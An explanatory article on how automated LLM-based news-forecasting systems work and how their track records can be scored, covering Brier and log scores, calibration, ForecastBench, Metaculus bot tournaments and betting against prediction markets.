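# Holding automated news-forecasting systems accountable for their track records

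## What automated news forecasters are and what it takes to score them

An automated news-forecasting system is software that reads news and data, predicts world events and publishes its predictions with little or no human editing. Most rely on large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. They cover events such as elections, wars, court rulings and interest-rate decisions. Their main output is the forecast, which states the probability that a described event will happen by a given date.

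People were scoring forecasts long before software made them. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting checkable predictions from political and economic experts, then waited to see which came true. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the experts did barely better than chance. Tetlock later described a small group of "superforecasters", whose forecasts over many questions had been measurably more accurate than most other people's. Superforecasters are now the usual human benchmark for forecasting software, and the best systems roughly match them on some public tests.

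### From a news story to a resolved forecast

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting company FutureSearch, documents most of the process in unusual detail. FutureSearch built the pipeline to test language models, so it has no publishing stage, but a system with readers needs nearly all of the pipeline's other parts.

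In the autumn of 2025, the pipeline began by collecting 2,000 news articles from around the world and 500 write-ups of company revenue forecasts. For each text, an agent (an LLM program that can search the web and choose its own next step) proposed one to seven rough questions about the future. Web access mattered at this stage because earlier trials without it produced outdated questions about whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025, when the mission had already been moved to 2026.

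Another agent then rewrote each rough question and added resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for what counts as the event happening and which source will be used to decide. Other agents graded the results for quality, ambiguity and whether software could later find the answer. Only 1,499 of the 14,073 candidates remained after grading and the removal of duplicates.

To make the forecasts, an agent next searched the live web for evidence on each question and stored what it found. An LLM then received that evidence in a single request and returned a probability.

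Asking an LLM for a single forecast is often not enough, because separate runs on the same question can differ a good deal. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem in a system built at the hedge fund Bridgewater. One run may miss a key article, while another may use the wrong base rate, or frequency of similar events. The system therefore runs several agents independently. A supervisor agent then finds where they disagree, runs extra searches on those points and produces a combined forecast. A plain average of the forecasts was hard to beat. When the researchers simply asked an LLM to read all the forecasts and settle on one, it gave too much weight to the outliers and did worse than the average. A final statistical step moves the combined forecast away from 50%, because LLMs hedge and may give 60% to an event that deserves 85%.

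Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* describes a different method, used by the startup Mantic. For the question "Will the United States attack Venezuela before 2026?", search agents gather reports on the military build-up in the Caribbean, President Trump's statements and the state of the Venezuelan economy. The LLM then outlines several scenarios that could lead to an attack, each with a likely timing, and weights them. The weighted timings are combined into one curve, which gives the probability of an attack before the deadline.

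World Monitor is the clearest case of a system that publishes its forecasts. It is a public dashboard of world events with an "AI Forecasts" panel that refreshes about once an hour and shows each forecast with its deadline and the rule that will decide it. The panel's label could mislead, because fixed rules set the percentage and an LLM writes the accompanying narrative, according to WorldMonitor's documentation. In a conflict zone, for example, the base probability starts at 35% once the count of recorded conflict events reaches 10, and climbs to 85% at 100 events. For some market and supply-chain forecasts, an LLM also supplies one input to the rules. The software can also blend in the price from a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, which means the price can be read as a probability.

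After a question's deadline, a person or a program has to decide what happened, which is called resolving the question. FutureSearch used three copies of an LLM agent to resolve 1,499 questions, and used a different model for the 131 on which the three disagreed. In total, 436 questions were resolved as yes, 1,058 as no, and five were voided, meaning that they were dropped from scoring because nobody could judge the outcome. A human expert then checked 100 of the questions by hand and found two wrong answers and two questions that the software should have voided. The expert voided three questions in all, one because a US government shutdown had stopped the data from coming out, and two because the criteria named a source that never published the figure.

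From that sample of 100, Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 4% of their questions need voiding, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where people write the questions. The comparison is encouraging but imprecise, because with so small a sample the margin of error runs from about 1% to just over 8%.

### Who runs these systems and who reads them

Besides World Monitor, the best-known operators in late 2026 are three startups, FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind these specialised systems. The most crowded field is on Metaculus, which runs tournaments for bots and had 274 of them in a single season, according to *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Some bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people. In August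 2026, bots named laertes, cassi and manticAI held three of the top five places, according to a leaderboard in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026).

World Monitor shows its forecasts on a panel that anyone can view, and also offers them as a data feed that other AI agents can query. FutureSearch and Preseen answer questions on request. For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander asked both whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040. FutureSearch took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and answered 7%. Preseen answered 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%, depending on how one read the question. A team of human superforecasters would have cost thousands of dollars and taken weeks, so the low price could bring in customers who would never have hired one, including people who want to check a claim in the news.

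It is hard to hold a seller accountable for forecasts made on request, because an answer sold to one customer doesn't have to appear anywhere else, whether it turns out right or wrong.

### Scoring five forecasts

Suppose that a system has published the five forecasts below and that all the deadlines have passed. The events are invented.

| Event | Forecast | Did it happen? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
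| The central bank cuts its rate in December | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| The two sides sign a ceasefire by 31 January | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| The prime minister survives the confidence vote | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| December inflation comes in above 3% | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| The governing party wins the most seats | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |

Each entry in the last column is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with yes counted as 1 and no as 0. For the rate cut this is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01. The average of the column is the Brier score, here 0.54 ÷ 5 = 0.108. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. In this example, one bad forecast on inflation accounts for two-thirds of the total.

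The "yes" and "no" entries depend on the resolution criteria, such as whether a 48-hour humanitarian pause counts as a ceasefire, whether one faction's signature is enough, and whose report of it decides. The question about colds was similarly ambiguous, because "halving colds" could mean halving the number of infections or the number of people who catch a cold. The United States does not routinely count either.

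The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance and reports p, the expected score is 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is smallest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. Reporting either 90% or 50% raises it to 0.25. The log score, the main alternative, is also proper. It is the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened, and it penalizes confident errors much more heavily. The inflation forecast gave 40% to the actual outcome, for a log score of −0.92. Had the system put 99% on high inflation, the log score would have been −4.6, whereas the squared gap in the Brier score can never exceed 1.

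Calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies, so that events given 70% happen about 70% of the time. A well-calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless if it lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. For example, saying 60% for all five events above would match the three-in-five frequency exactly, but the Brier score would be 0.24 because every event received the same probability.

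Five forecasts also cannot establish calibration. The table contains only one forecast at 70%, and a single outcome cannot show whether that probability was right. If events in a given band happen 70% of the time, it takes roughly 85 independent forecasts in that band to reduce the usual margin of error (two standard errors) to ten percentage points. For this reason, Bosse and colleagues call forecasting an especially "sample-hungry" skill to measure.

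### Why "right 85% of the time" means little

A percentage of correct calls is easier to advertise than a Brier score, but calculating it requires rounding each probability to yes or no. After rounding, the five forecasts in the table are 80% right. Forecasts of 51%, 49%, 51%, 51% and 51% on the same events would also be 80% right, even though they barely differ from even odds and have a Brier score of 0.244.

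The larger problem is that a hit rate depends on how difficult the questions are. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of predicting whether the sun will rise tomorrow, where a perfect hit rate is no achievement. Questions drawn from the news are less trivial, but they mostly resolve "no", since most things that might happen by a given date do not. About 71% of FutureSearch's questions resolved "no", so a program that gave that answer every time would have been right about 71% of the time. On a set of questions where only 15% of the events occur, the same program would be right 85% of the time.

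A forecaster can score well above zero without knowing anything about individual questions. Mantic reports results on a rescaled log score, where a constant 50% earns 0 points and perfect foresight earns 100. According to Thinking Machines, a constant answer of 18.8%, the share of questions that resolved yes in the previous tournament, earns 22.3. That is nearly half of the 45.8 points earned by Mantic's specially trained model.

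A forecaster's score depends on the questions it is asked, as the Bridgewater system shows. The system scored 0.1076 on questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, and 0.1258 on a harder set that Alur and colleagues drew from a prediction market (lower is better). Neither score means much without a comparison on the same questions. Superforecasters scored 0.1110 on the ForecastBench questions, which is statistically indistinguishable from the system's score. The market's own prices scored 0.1106 on the harder set, better than the system.

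A score therefore needs a comparison, ideally with other forecasters who answered the same questions at the same time. Even prominent comparisons fall short of this. ForecastBench's superforecasters answered in 2024, while today's systems face new questions, and questions can differ greatly in difficulty. In Harford's example, whether Scotland will declare independence within weeks is far easier to forecast than whether Vladimir Putin will be president of Russia at the end of 2030. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but by its own account the method "grows less reliable over time". In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, written for the forecasting firm Good Judgment, Hatch raises the same objection and wants a direct contest instead.

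### What accountability can mean

Scoring is only part of holding a forecaster to account. Accountability can mean a complete record, an independent check of that record, or consequences for poor forecasts. A system may have any one of these without the others.

A complete track record lists every forecast a system has made and what became of it, including misses, voided forecasts and those still pending. In *We Grade Our Own Forecasts*, Habib describes the familiar alternative of making many confident calls, showing off the hits and letting the misses expire quietly. The record also has to specify which probability is scored when a forecast is revised. World Monitor's rule is to score the first one published, which is sensible because a forecast revised to 95% on the eve of a vote would otherwise hide weeks of error.

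In an independent check, someone other than the operator chooses the questions, decides the outcomes, or can at least recompute the scores. Metaculus does this for the bots in its tournaments. World Monitor grades its own forecasts, and in October 2026 it withdrew its published scores after an audit found errors in them.

A bot that trades on a prediction market loses money when it is wrong. A bot in the current Metaculus Cup risks only some reputation and its share of a $5,000 prize pool (Metaculus, 2026). An operator can also impose a consequence on itself. WorldMonitor, for example, has stopped publishing forecasts about cyberattacks until it has a way to check them. A company that sells answers privately mainly risks losing customers, who can leave over bad forecasts only if they find out the forecasts were bad.

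People disagree about how to hold automated news forecasters accountable. Some want every forecast scored in public. Others prefer to look at bets, because they think forecasters are more careful when they have money at stake than when they are ranked on a leaderboard. Others want auditors to examine the evidence and reasoning behind a forecast as well as the outcome, and sceptics doubt that even a complete track record proves much about the next forecast. Much of the disagreement depends on questions that evidence can help settle: whether anyone can score a vaguely worded prediction, how pundits have fared when no one scored them, whether scoring leads forecasters to give honest probabilities or to game the score, and how far a published record can mislead the people who rely on it.

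## The case for scoring every forecast in public

In the 1980s, highly respected analysts held very different views of how the cold war was going. According to Harford, this made Philip Tetlock wonder what the word "expert" could mean, so he started collecting experts' predictions. More argument was unlikely to settle who was right, but a dated prediction would eventually come true or fail. Harford thinks the same test suits language models, because they too are good at producing plausible justifications for their claims.

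Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose benchmark, ForecastBench, is one of the two main public scoreboards for AI forecasters. The other is Metaculus' FutureEval, which ranks major AI models that all receive the same prompt, runs tournaments for outside developers' bots, and compares the bots with professional human forecasters (*FutureEval*, 2026).

Both scoreboards ask for numerical probabilities, fix the resolution criteria in advance and publish all the scores, including the bad ones. Supporters of public scoring want automated news-forecasting systems to meet the same standard. An operator whose system says only that a ceasefire "could well" happen can claim to have been right either way. Fixed criteria and a complete record prevent the operator from arguing over the outcome or hiding misses.

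An open scoreboard also gives unknown forecasters a way to prove themselves. According to Metaculus, hobbyists built seven of the ten best bots in FutureEval's spring 2026 tournament, including two of the top three. A reader who judged forecasters by their reputation or the size of their company would probably have ignored most of these hobbyists.

### Why an honest probability gets the best expected score

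Public scores are of little use if forecasters can improve them by misreporting what they think. The Brier score prevents this for any probability, not just the 70% in the earlier example, at least if the forecaster wants the best average score. Suppose that a forecaster believes an event has probability *p* and reports *r*. If the event happens, the squared gap is (1 − r)², and if it does not, the squared gap is r². Weighting the two cases by the forecaster's own belief gives the expected score:

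p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p = (r − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term, *p*(1 − *p*), reflects how uncertain the event is and does not depend on the forecaster's report. The other term is the squared difference between the report and the belief. It is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise, so the forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting *p*.

Squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome is essential, because scoring by the plain gap would encourage forecasters to report false certainty. Under plain-gap scoring, a forecaster who believed an event was 60% likely would expect a score of 0.48 from reporting 60% and a better score of 0.40 from reporting 100%.

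For an automated system, *p* is best understood as the software's estimate before anyone adjusts it for publication. An operator might want to adjust it because, for example, an alarming number attracts more readers. Under the formula, moving a forecast by 20 percentage points worsens the expected Brier score by 0.04, but moving it by five points worsens it by only 0.0025. The Brier score therefore discourages large distortions much more than small ones, and an operator with a commercial reason to turn 55% into 60% would hardly notice the penalty.

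### Confident misses under the log score

The expected log score is *p* ln(*r*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *r*), which is also best when *r* equals *p*. Unlike Brier scores, log scores are better when they are higher. The table compares the two scores for an event that did not happen.

| Probability given to the event | Squared gap (Brier) | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.810 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.980 | −4.61 |
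| 99.9% | 0.998 | −6.91 |
| 100% | 1.000 | Minus infinity |

When an event doesn't happen, having forecast it at 99.9% rather than 99% barely changes the squared gap but makes the log score worse by 2.3. A single wrong forecast of 100% adds an infinite penalty to a log-score record, which no later forecasts can offset.

The choice between the Brier score and the log score matters most for rare disasters. Suppose a system puts the chance of an invasion at 1% but publishes 0.1%. This tenfold understatement adds 0.00008 to its expected Brier penalty. Publishing 60% for an event that the system puts at 50% adds 0.01, more than 120 times as much. Under the log score, the 60% forecast adds only about one and a half times as much as the understated invasion risk. Readers who rely on a system to warn them about wars or defaults would have good reason to prefer the log score.

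The log score's severity becomes a problem when some questions are resolved wrongly. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster can then get a better log score by avoiding extreme probabilities than by reporting the true probability. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, software that looked up the answers got between 1% and 5% of them wrong. Paleka and colleagues recommend reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and calibration together, because each has its own weaknesses.

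### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score alone does not show what a forecaster did well or badly. In 1973 the American meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to split it into three parts. The method first groups together all the forecasts that gave the same probability. It then compares how often the events in each group happened with the stated probability and with the frequency across all the questions:

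Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base-rate uncertainty

Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, so it grows as the forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Both averages give larger groups more weight. Base-rate uncertainty is *b*(1 − *b*), where *b* is the share of all events that happened. It depends only on the questions, so it is the same for everyone who answers them.

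Paleka and colleagues use the election of a pope to show why calibration is not enough. In their example, a forecaster estimates each of 100 cardinals' chances of becoming pope. One forecaster gives every cardinal 1%. Exactly one is elected, so this forecaster is perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any of them. Another forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners and about 0.5% to each of the other 95. One of the five is elected, so events given 10% happened 20% of the time, and the second forecaster looks less well calibrated. Murphy's split gives the following results for this example.

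| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base-rate uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% for every cardinal | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Five front-runners at 10%, the rest at 0.5% | 0.0005 | 0.0019 | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |

The second forecaster is slightly worse on calibration, but its gain on discrimination is nearly four times as large as that loss. Its overall Brier score is about 14% better, and its average penalty under the log score is 43% smaller.

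The second forecaster's better score depended on the winner being one of the five. If the cardinals had elected anyone else, the Brier score would have been 0.0104, which is worse than giving everyone 1%. But if front-runners win about half the time, the second approach averages 0.0095, which is still better than the first. One conclave cannot show whether that assumption is right, and a scoreboard would have to cover many similar contests to separate skill from luck.

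The developer of an automated system could advertise its calibration in the same misleading way, so a public record should also include a measure of discrimination, or at least an overall score that depends on discrimination.

### The precedent of weather forecasting

Supporters of public scoring often point to weather forecasting, where much of the mathematics of scoring began. Glenn Brier, who proposed the Brier score in 1950, worked at the US Weather Bureau. Its successor, the National Weather Service, has given the public probabilities of rain since the 1960s. These forecasts had clear resolution criteria. Rain usually meant at least a hundredth of an inch in the gauge during a stated period, and forecasters knew within a day or so whether it had fallen.

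In 1977 Murphy and Robert Winkler published data on the reliability of several years of rain forecasts from Chicago. Across almost the whole range of probabilities, it rained about as often as the forecasters had predicted. When they said 30%, for example, it rained about 30% of the time. The forecasters used their own judgment along with computer guidance, so the data showed that people can learn to assign accurate probabilities to uncertain events.

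Commercial forecasts were less reliable. In 2008 Eric Bickel and Seong Dae Kim published a study of the Weather Channel's rain forecasts for 42 places in the United States, and found that the channel's low probabilities overstated the chance of rain. Nate Silver, the American statistician, later wrote in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that when the channel said there was a 20% chance of rain, it rained only about 5% of the time. The likely reason is that people are angrier when unexpected rain ruins their plans than when they prepare for rain that doesn't come.

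News forecasting could develop a similar bias, because an operator that gave a low probability to a war that broke out would probably face more criticism than one that gave a high probability to a war that never came. The Weather Channel's record shows that publishing numbers does not remove the temptation to overstate risks. But because the channel published numbers, outsiders could find and measure its bias, which they could not have done with forecasts of "possible showers".

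Weather forecasters have the advantage of answering nearly the same question every day, while a news-forecasting system may have to forecast a coup, a court ruling and an inflation figure in one morning. The system can collect thousands of outcomes, but it is less clear that skill on one kind of question carries over to another.

### Comparing forecasters who answered different questions

Raw Brier scores from different sets of questions cannot be compared because of the base-rate term in Murphy's split. A forecaster who knows only the base rate will score about 0.25 on questions where half the events happen, and 0.0475 on questions where 5% do. The second score looks five times better, although the forecaster knows no more about the individual events.

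Averaging over a mixed set of questions can also hide skill. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that are close to coin tosses and 50 about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but knows only the base rate for the coin tosses, and averages about 0.125 (lower is better). Another has no insight into the rare events but scores 0.15 instead of 0.25 on the coin tosses, so it averages about 0.10 and ranks higher.

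The simplest remedy is to compare two forecasters on one question at a time. Metaculus does this with its head-to-head score. If the event happens, the score is 100 × ln(a/b), where *a* and *b* are the probabilities the two forecasters gave it. For example, if a bot forecasts 80% and a professional forecasts 70%, the bot gains 13 points when the event happens and loses 41 when it does not. A hard question lowers both forecasters' log scores, and taking the difference largely removes this effect. The bot can't control its opponent's forecast, so it still gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually estimates, although a prize for finishing first can change that incentive.

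Metaculus also calculates a peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else who answered the question. The scores on a question add up to zero, so a positive score means the forecaster did better than the group's average. The score does not measure how good the group was, and Metaculus warns that a good score against bots is not the same as a good score against its human users.

ForecastBench is designed to compare AI systems released years apart, which may have no questions in common. It does this with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score, which Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explain in *How well can large language models predict the future?* For questions taken from prediction markets, the benchmark estimates difficulty from how well the market predicted the outcome. For the others, it uses a statistical model that treats each forecaster's score on a question as a combination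 of the question's difficulty and the forecaster's skill, and estimates both from all the scores at once. The adjustment reduces the penalty for doing badly on hard questions and the credit for doing well on easy ones.

Two forecasters who answered different questions can be compared through a third who answered both sets. In an invented example where lower scores are better, forecaster A scores 0.10 on a set of questions where forecaster B scores 0.12. On another set, B scores 0.20 and forecaster C scores 0.17. A's raw score is much better than C's, but A beat B by only 0.02 and C beat B by 0.03, so C is probably slightly better than A, and the second set was harder. This conclusion depends on B being equally skilled on both sets. When two forecasters are linked through a long series of others, small errors at each step can add up to a large one.

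### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

Public scoring has already helped settle one disagreement about AI. Bastani and colleagues recall that in 2025 Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two. Both are known for thinking carefully about evidence, so readers had no obvious way to choose between them.

ForecastBench tests AI systems on 500 yes-or-no questions about the future every two weeks and updates the scores each night as events resolve. Half of the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. Software writes the other half from databases, using fixed templates. One of these "dataset" questions might be whether the Philippines will have more riots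 in a given month than its recent average. The benchmark gives the two halves equal weight and ranks a new system only after 50 days, since early results can be unreliable.

In the autumn of 2025, superforecasters were still ahead of AI. Their difficulty-adjusted Brier score was 0.081, against 0.101 for the best language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Always answering 50% would have scored 0.25, so the superforecasters had covered 68% of the distance from there to a perfect score of 0, and GPT-4.5 had covered 60%. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and projected that AI would catch up in November 2026, with a 95% range from December 2025 to January 2028.

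Parity came a little sooner. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best was from the startup Cassi AI, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. Cowen's estimate was much closer than Silver's.

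"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was exactly as accurate as the superforecasters and could not reject it. The p-value for Cassi's system was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large, in the direction tested, about 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. A real but modest difference could easily produce results like these. The institute says the results are more consistent with parity than with a clear win for AI.

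The comparison also depends heavily on the difficulty adjustment, because the superforecasters last gave their predictions in 2024. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so Bastani and colleagues had to compare them through other models tested in between. The time gap is even longer for the systems of 2026. The institute planned a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, which would make the comparison more direct.

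Another reason for caution is that published scores can change even when forecasters make no new forecasts. ForecastBench now reports its results as an index, which Epoch AI describes as a scale from 0 to 100, with 50 for an uninformed guess. In Harford's account from the autumn of 2026, superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI systems 68.8 and ordinary people 62.8. An index of 68.9 corresponds to a Brier score of about 0.097, noticeably worse than the superforecasters' 0.081 a year earlier, though they had made no new forecasts in the meantime. The change must come from questions that had since resolved or from the way the benchmark adjusts and averages its scores. It is therefore safer to compare scores published on the same date.

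Some of the systems may also owe their accuracy to market prices. When Bastani and colleagues gave language models the current market price with each market question, several models copied it. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices, and 26 of its 122 answers matched them exactly. Markets are fairly accurate, so copying their prices produces a good score but reveals little about the model. The researchers found the problem because they had kept every forecast. They now run a separate leaderboard for models that receive no market prices or other outside help.

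Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that the problem remains for the top-ranked systems, which can look up prices themselves. It also objects that some of the "market" questions are really database questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but both objections are reasonable. Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every system the market price and scoring it on how much it improves on that price.

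### Bots against professional forecasters on Metaculus

FutureEval avoids the largest weakness in the ForecastBench comparison, because people and bots answer the same questions at nearly the same time. In spring 2026, 173 bots took part in a tournament of 327 questions, of which Metaculus annulled 30 and scored the other 297. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their past results on the platform, answered 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other. The bots answered in the last hour and a half of that period and could not see what the professionals had said.

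Metaculus then compared a team of the ten best bots with the team of ten professionals, usually using each team's median forecast. It chose the bots by their results on questions the professionals had not answered. If it had chosen the ten bots that did best on the shared questions, some of them would have been merely lucky.

The table shows how the bot team has done. A negative score means that the professionals were more accurate.

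| Season | Bot team's average head-to-head score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Roughly −7 to 6 (calculated from the p-value) |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the bots typically gave about 18% less probability to what happened than the professionals did. If the professionals said 70%, for example, the bots might have said 57%. Metaculus found that the Q2 2025 result was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00001). At that point the bots had shown no clear improvement in four seasons, and a reader could reasonably have concluded that they were stuck.

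Wilson (2026) reported in *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* that most of the gap between professionals and bots had gone by spring 2026. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. In the summer the difference fell to about a quarter of a point. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result, so two equally good teams would show a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. The confidence interval still allows a modest lead for either side, and the small change between spring and summer could easily be chance.

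The best individual professionals kept a clearer advantage. When Metaculus ranked people and bots together, professionals took nine of the top ten places in the spring. In the summer they took six of the top ten, including the first four. These rankings are less reliable than the team comparison, because with more competitors, someone is more likely to rank too high or too low by chance.

AI's results look better in the Metaculus Cup. People finished first and second in the spring 2026 Cup, and Preseen's system came third. In the summer Cup, AI systems took the top two places, as AFP (2026) reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. No AI had won the Cup before. However, each Cup has only about fifty questions, and Astral Codex Ten points out that all such contests involve a lot of luck. FutureEval provides better evidence of how people and AI systems compare, since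 it measures the average gap between two teams and estimates how much of that gap could be chance.

Results like these have changed the mind of the forecaster Robert de Neufville. In 2025 he wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, with bots near the top of the summer Cup, he wrote that the models were now close. He has been working with Preseen and so has a stake, but anyone who doubts his conclusion can check the same leaderboard.

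Public results also help developers learn what works. In the spring, Metaculus ran eight pairs of bots. The two bots in each pair differed only in how much reasoning the language model did before answering, and the one that reasoned more did better in all eight pairs. All the pairs answered the same questions, so the results are not independent, but they are still more useful than a company's own claim that its new model reasons more.

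The bots also varied widely in accuracy in the summer results. A team of the ten best nearly matched the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. An operator therefore cannot cite the success of AI forecasters in general as evidence that its own system is accurate.

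## The case for judging forecasters by their bets

Shortly before the 2012 US presidential election, Nate Silver's statistical model made Barack Obama the clear favourite. The television host Joe Scarborough called the race a toss-up and mocked anyone who said otherwise. Silver offered him a $1,000 bet at even odds, with the loser paying a charity. Someone who thought the race was a toss-up would have expected to break even on that bet, so the offer tested whether Scarborough believed what he said.

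The economist Alex Tabarrok (2012), in *A bet is a tax on bullshit*, defended the offer, arguing that pundits can exaggerate without losing money unless they have to bet on their claims. Robin Hanson, Tabarrok's colleague at George Mason University, had argued since the early 1990s for betting markets on scientific and policy questions. Anyone who thinks the price in such a market is wrong can profit by trading against it, which pushes the price towards a better estimate. Their colleague Bryan Caplan summed up the shared view on Econlib (2013), writing that bets are a very good way to find out what people really think and who is right.

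Judging forecasting software by its bets is a harder test than ranking it on a scoreboard. If a prediction market already puts a ceasefire at 60%, a system that also forecasts 60% gives readers no new information, and one that copies the price would never place a bet. A system that forecasts 70% is useful only if betting on such disagreements makes money overall. Paleka and colleagues propose live trading for profit as the final test for language-model forecasters, and they want developers to report the results by topic and by how far ahead the forecasts looked. Live trading also rules out leakage, because the system bets before the outcome exists.

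### How betting profit relates to the log score

A prediction-market contract typically pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose that the contract costs *q* dollars and a bettor puts the probability at *p*, which is higher than *q*. The bettor should buy, but how much? John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, gave an answer in 1956. His rule maximizes the expected logarithm of the bettor's wealth, which gives the fastest growth in the long run. The bettor should spend this fraction of the account:

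f = (p − q)/(1 − q)

Each dollar in the account then buys *f*/*q* contracts. If the event happens, the account is multiplied by 1 − *f* + *f*/*q*, which simplifies to *p*/*q*. If it doesn't, the account is multiplied by 1 − *f*, which equals (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*). A bettor who thinks the price is too high buys "no" contracts instead and gets the same two factors.

Taking logarithms gives ln(p) − ln(q) in the first case and ln(1 − p) − ln(1 − q) in the second. In both cases, the change in log wealth is the bettor's log score minus the market's. The table shows the calculation for a $1,000 account, a belief of 70% and a price of 60 cents. Under the rule, the bettor spends a quarter of the account.

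| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Account after the bet | $1,166.67 | $750.00 |
| Growth factor | 0.7/0.6 = 1.167 | 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 |
| Bettor's log score | −0.357 | −1.204 |
| Market's log score | −0.511 | −0.916 |
| Difference | 0.154 | −0.288 |

The last row, multiplied by 100, is the head-to-head score that Metaculus uses, with the market as the opponent. A Kelly bettor's profits therefore contain the same information as a log-score comparison with the price. The log score's infinite penalty for a wrong forecast of 100% also has an equivalent in betting, since a Kelly bettor who is certain of an outcome stakes the whole account and loses all of it if wrong.

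If the true probability is 70%, repeating this bet typically grows the account by about 2.2% per bet over the long run. If the market's 60% is right, the account shrinks by about as much. Any one bet wins or loses far more than this average, so it would take roughly 350 similar, independent bets for the expected gain to reach two standard errors. A few profitable months with a few dozen bets are therefore weak evidence of skill.

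The formula also assumes that the bettor can buy any amount at the quoted price, pays no fees and follows Kelly's rule exactly. Real trading records depart from all three.

### Language models against market prices

Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster would have failed a test that required it to be more accurate than the market. Alur and colleagues tested it on 322 contracts about politics, economics and technology that settled in April and May 2025. They asked for a forecast on five dates before each contract settled, which made 1,610 questions. The system's Brier score was 0.126 and the market's was 0.111 (lower is better). But a weighted average of the two forecasts scored 0.106. The best weighting gave the system about a third of the weight, with a 95% confidence interval from 12% to 47%.

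A forecasting system can be less accurate than the market price and still improve on it when the two are averaged, because some of their errors cancel out. A bettor could use such a system by moving only part of the way from the price to the forecast. With a price of 60 cents and a forecast of 70%, giving the forecast a one-third weight produces an estimate of 63.3%, and Kelly's rule would then stake about 8% of the account instead of 25%.

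The evidence for the mix has limits. The 1,610 questions contain at most 322 independent results, because the five forecasts on each contract share one outcome. The test was a backtest, and the researchers estimate that about 1.65% of their search results revealed information from after the forecast date. Removing the suspicious cases hardly changed the system's score on ForecastBench, but they report no such check for the market questions. A live test in August 2025 covered 64 contracts, too few to distinguish the system's score of 0.100 from the market's 0.111.

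In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) later found no benefit from mixing model forecasts with market prices. Every two days from mid-September 2026, they saved web search results for 150 open questions on Kalshi and Polymarket, two of the largest prediction markets. After the events had settled, they gave the saved results to four language models, all released before the questions opened. On the 144 questions with outcomes, the models' final forecasts scored between 0.217 and 0.244 (lower is better), while the market scored 0.176. Even a mix weighted towards the market did worse than the market alone. The researchers also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, released after the questions had settled, to see whether a newer model would close the gap. It scored 0.208, still well behind the market.

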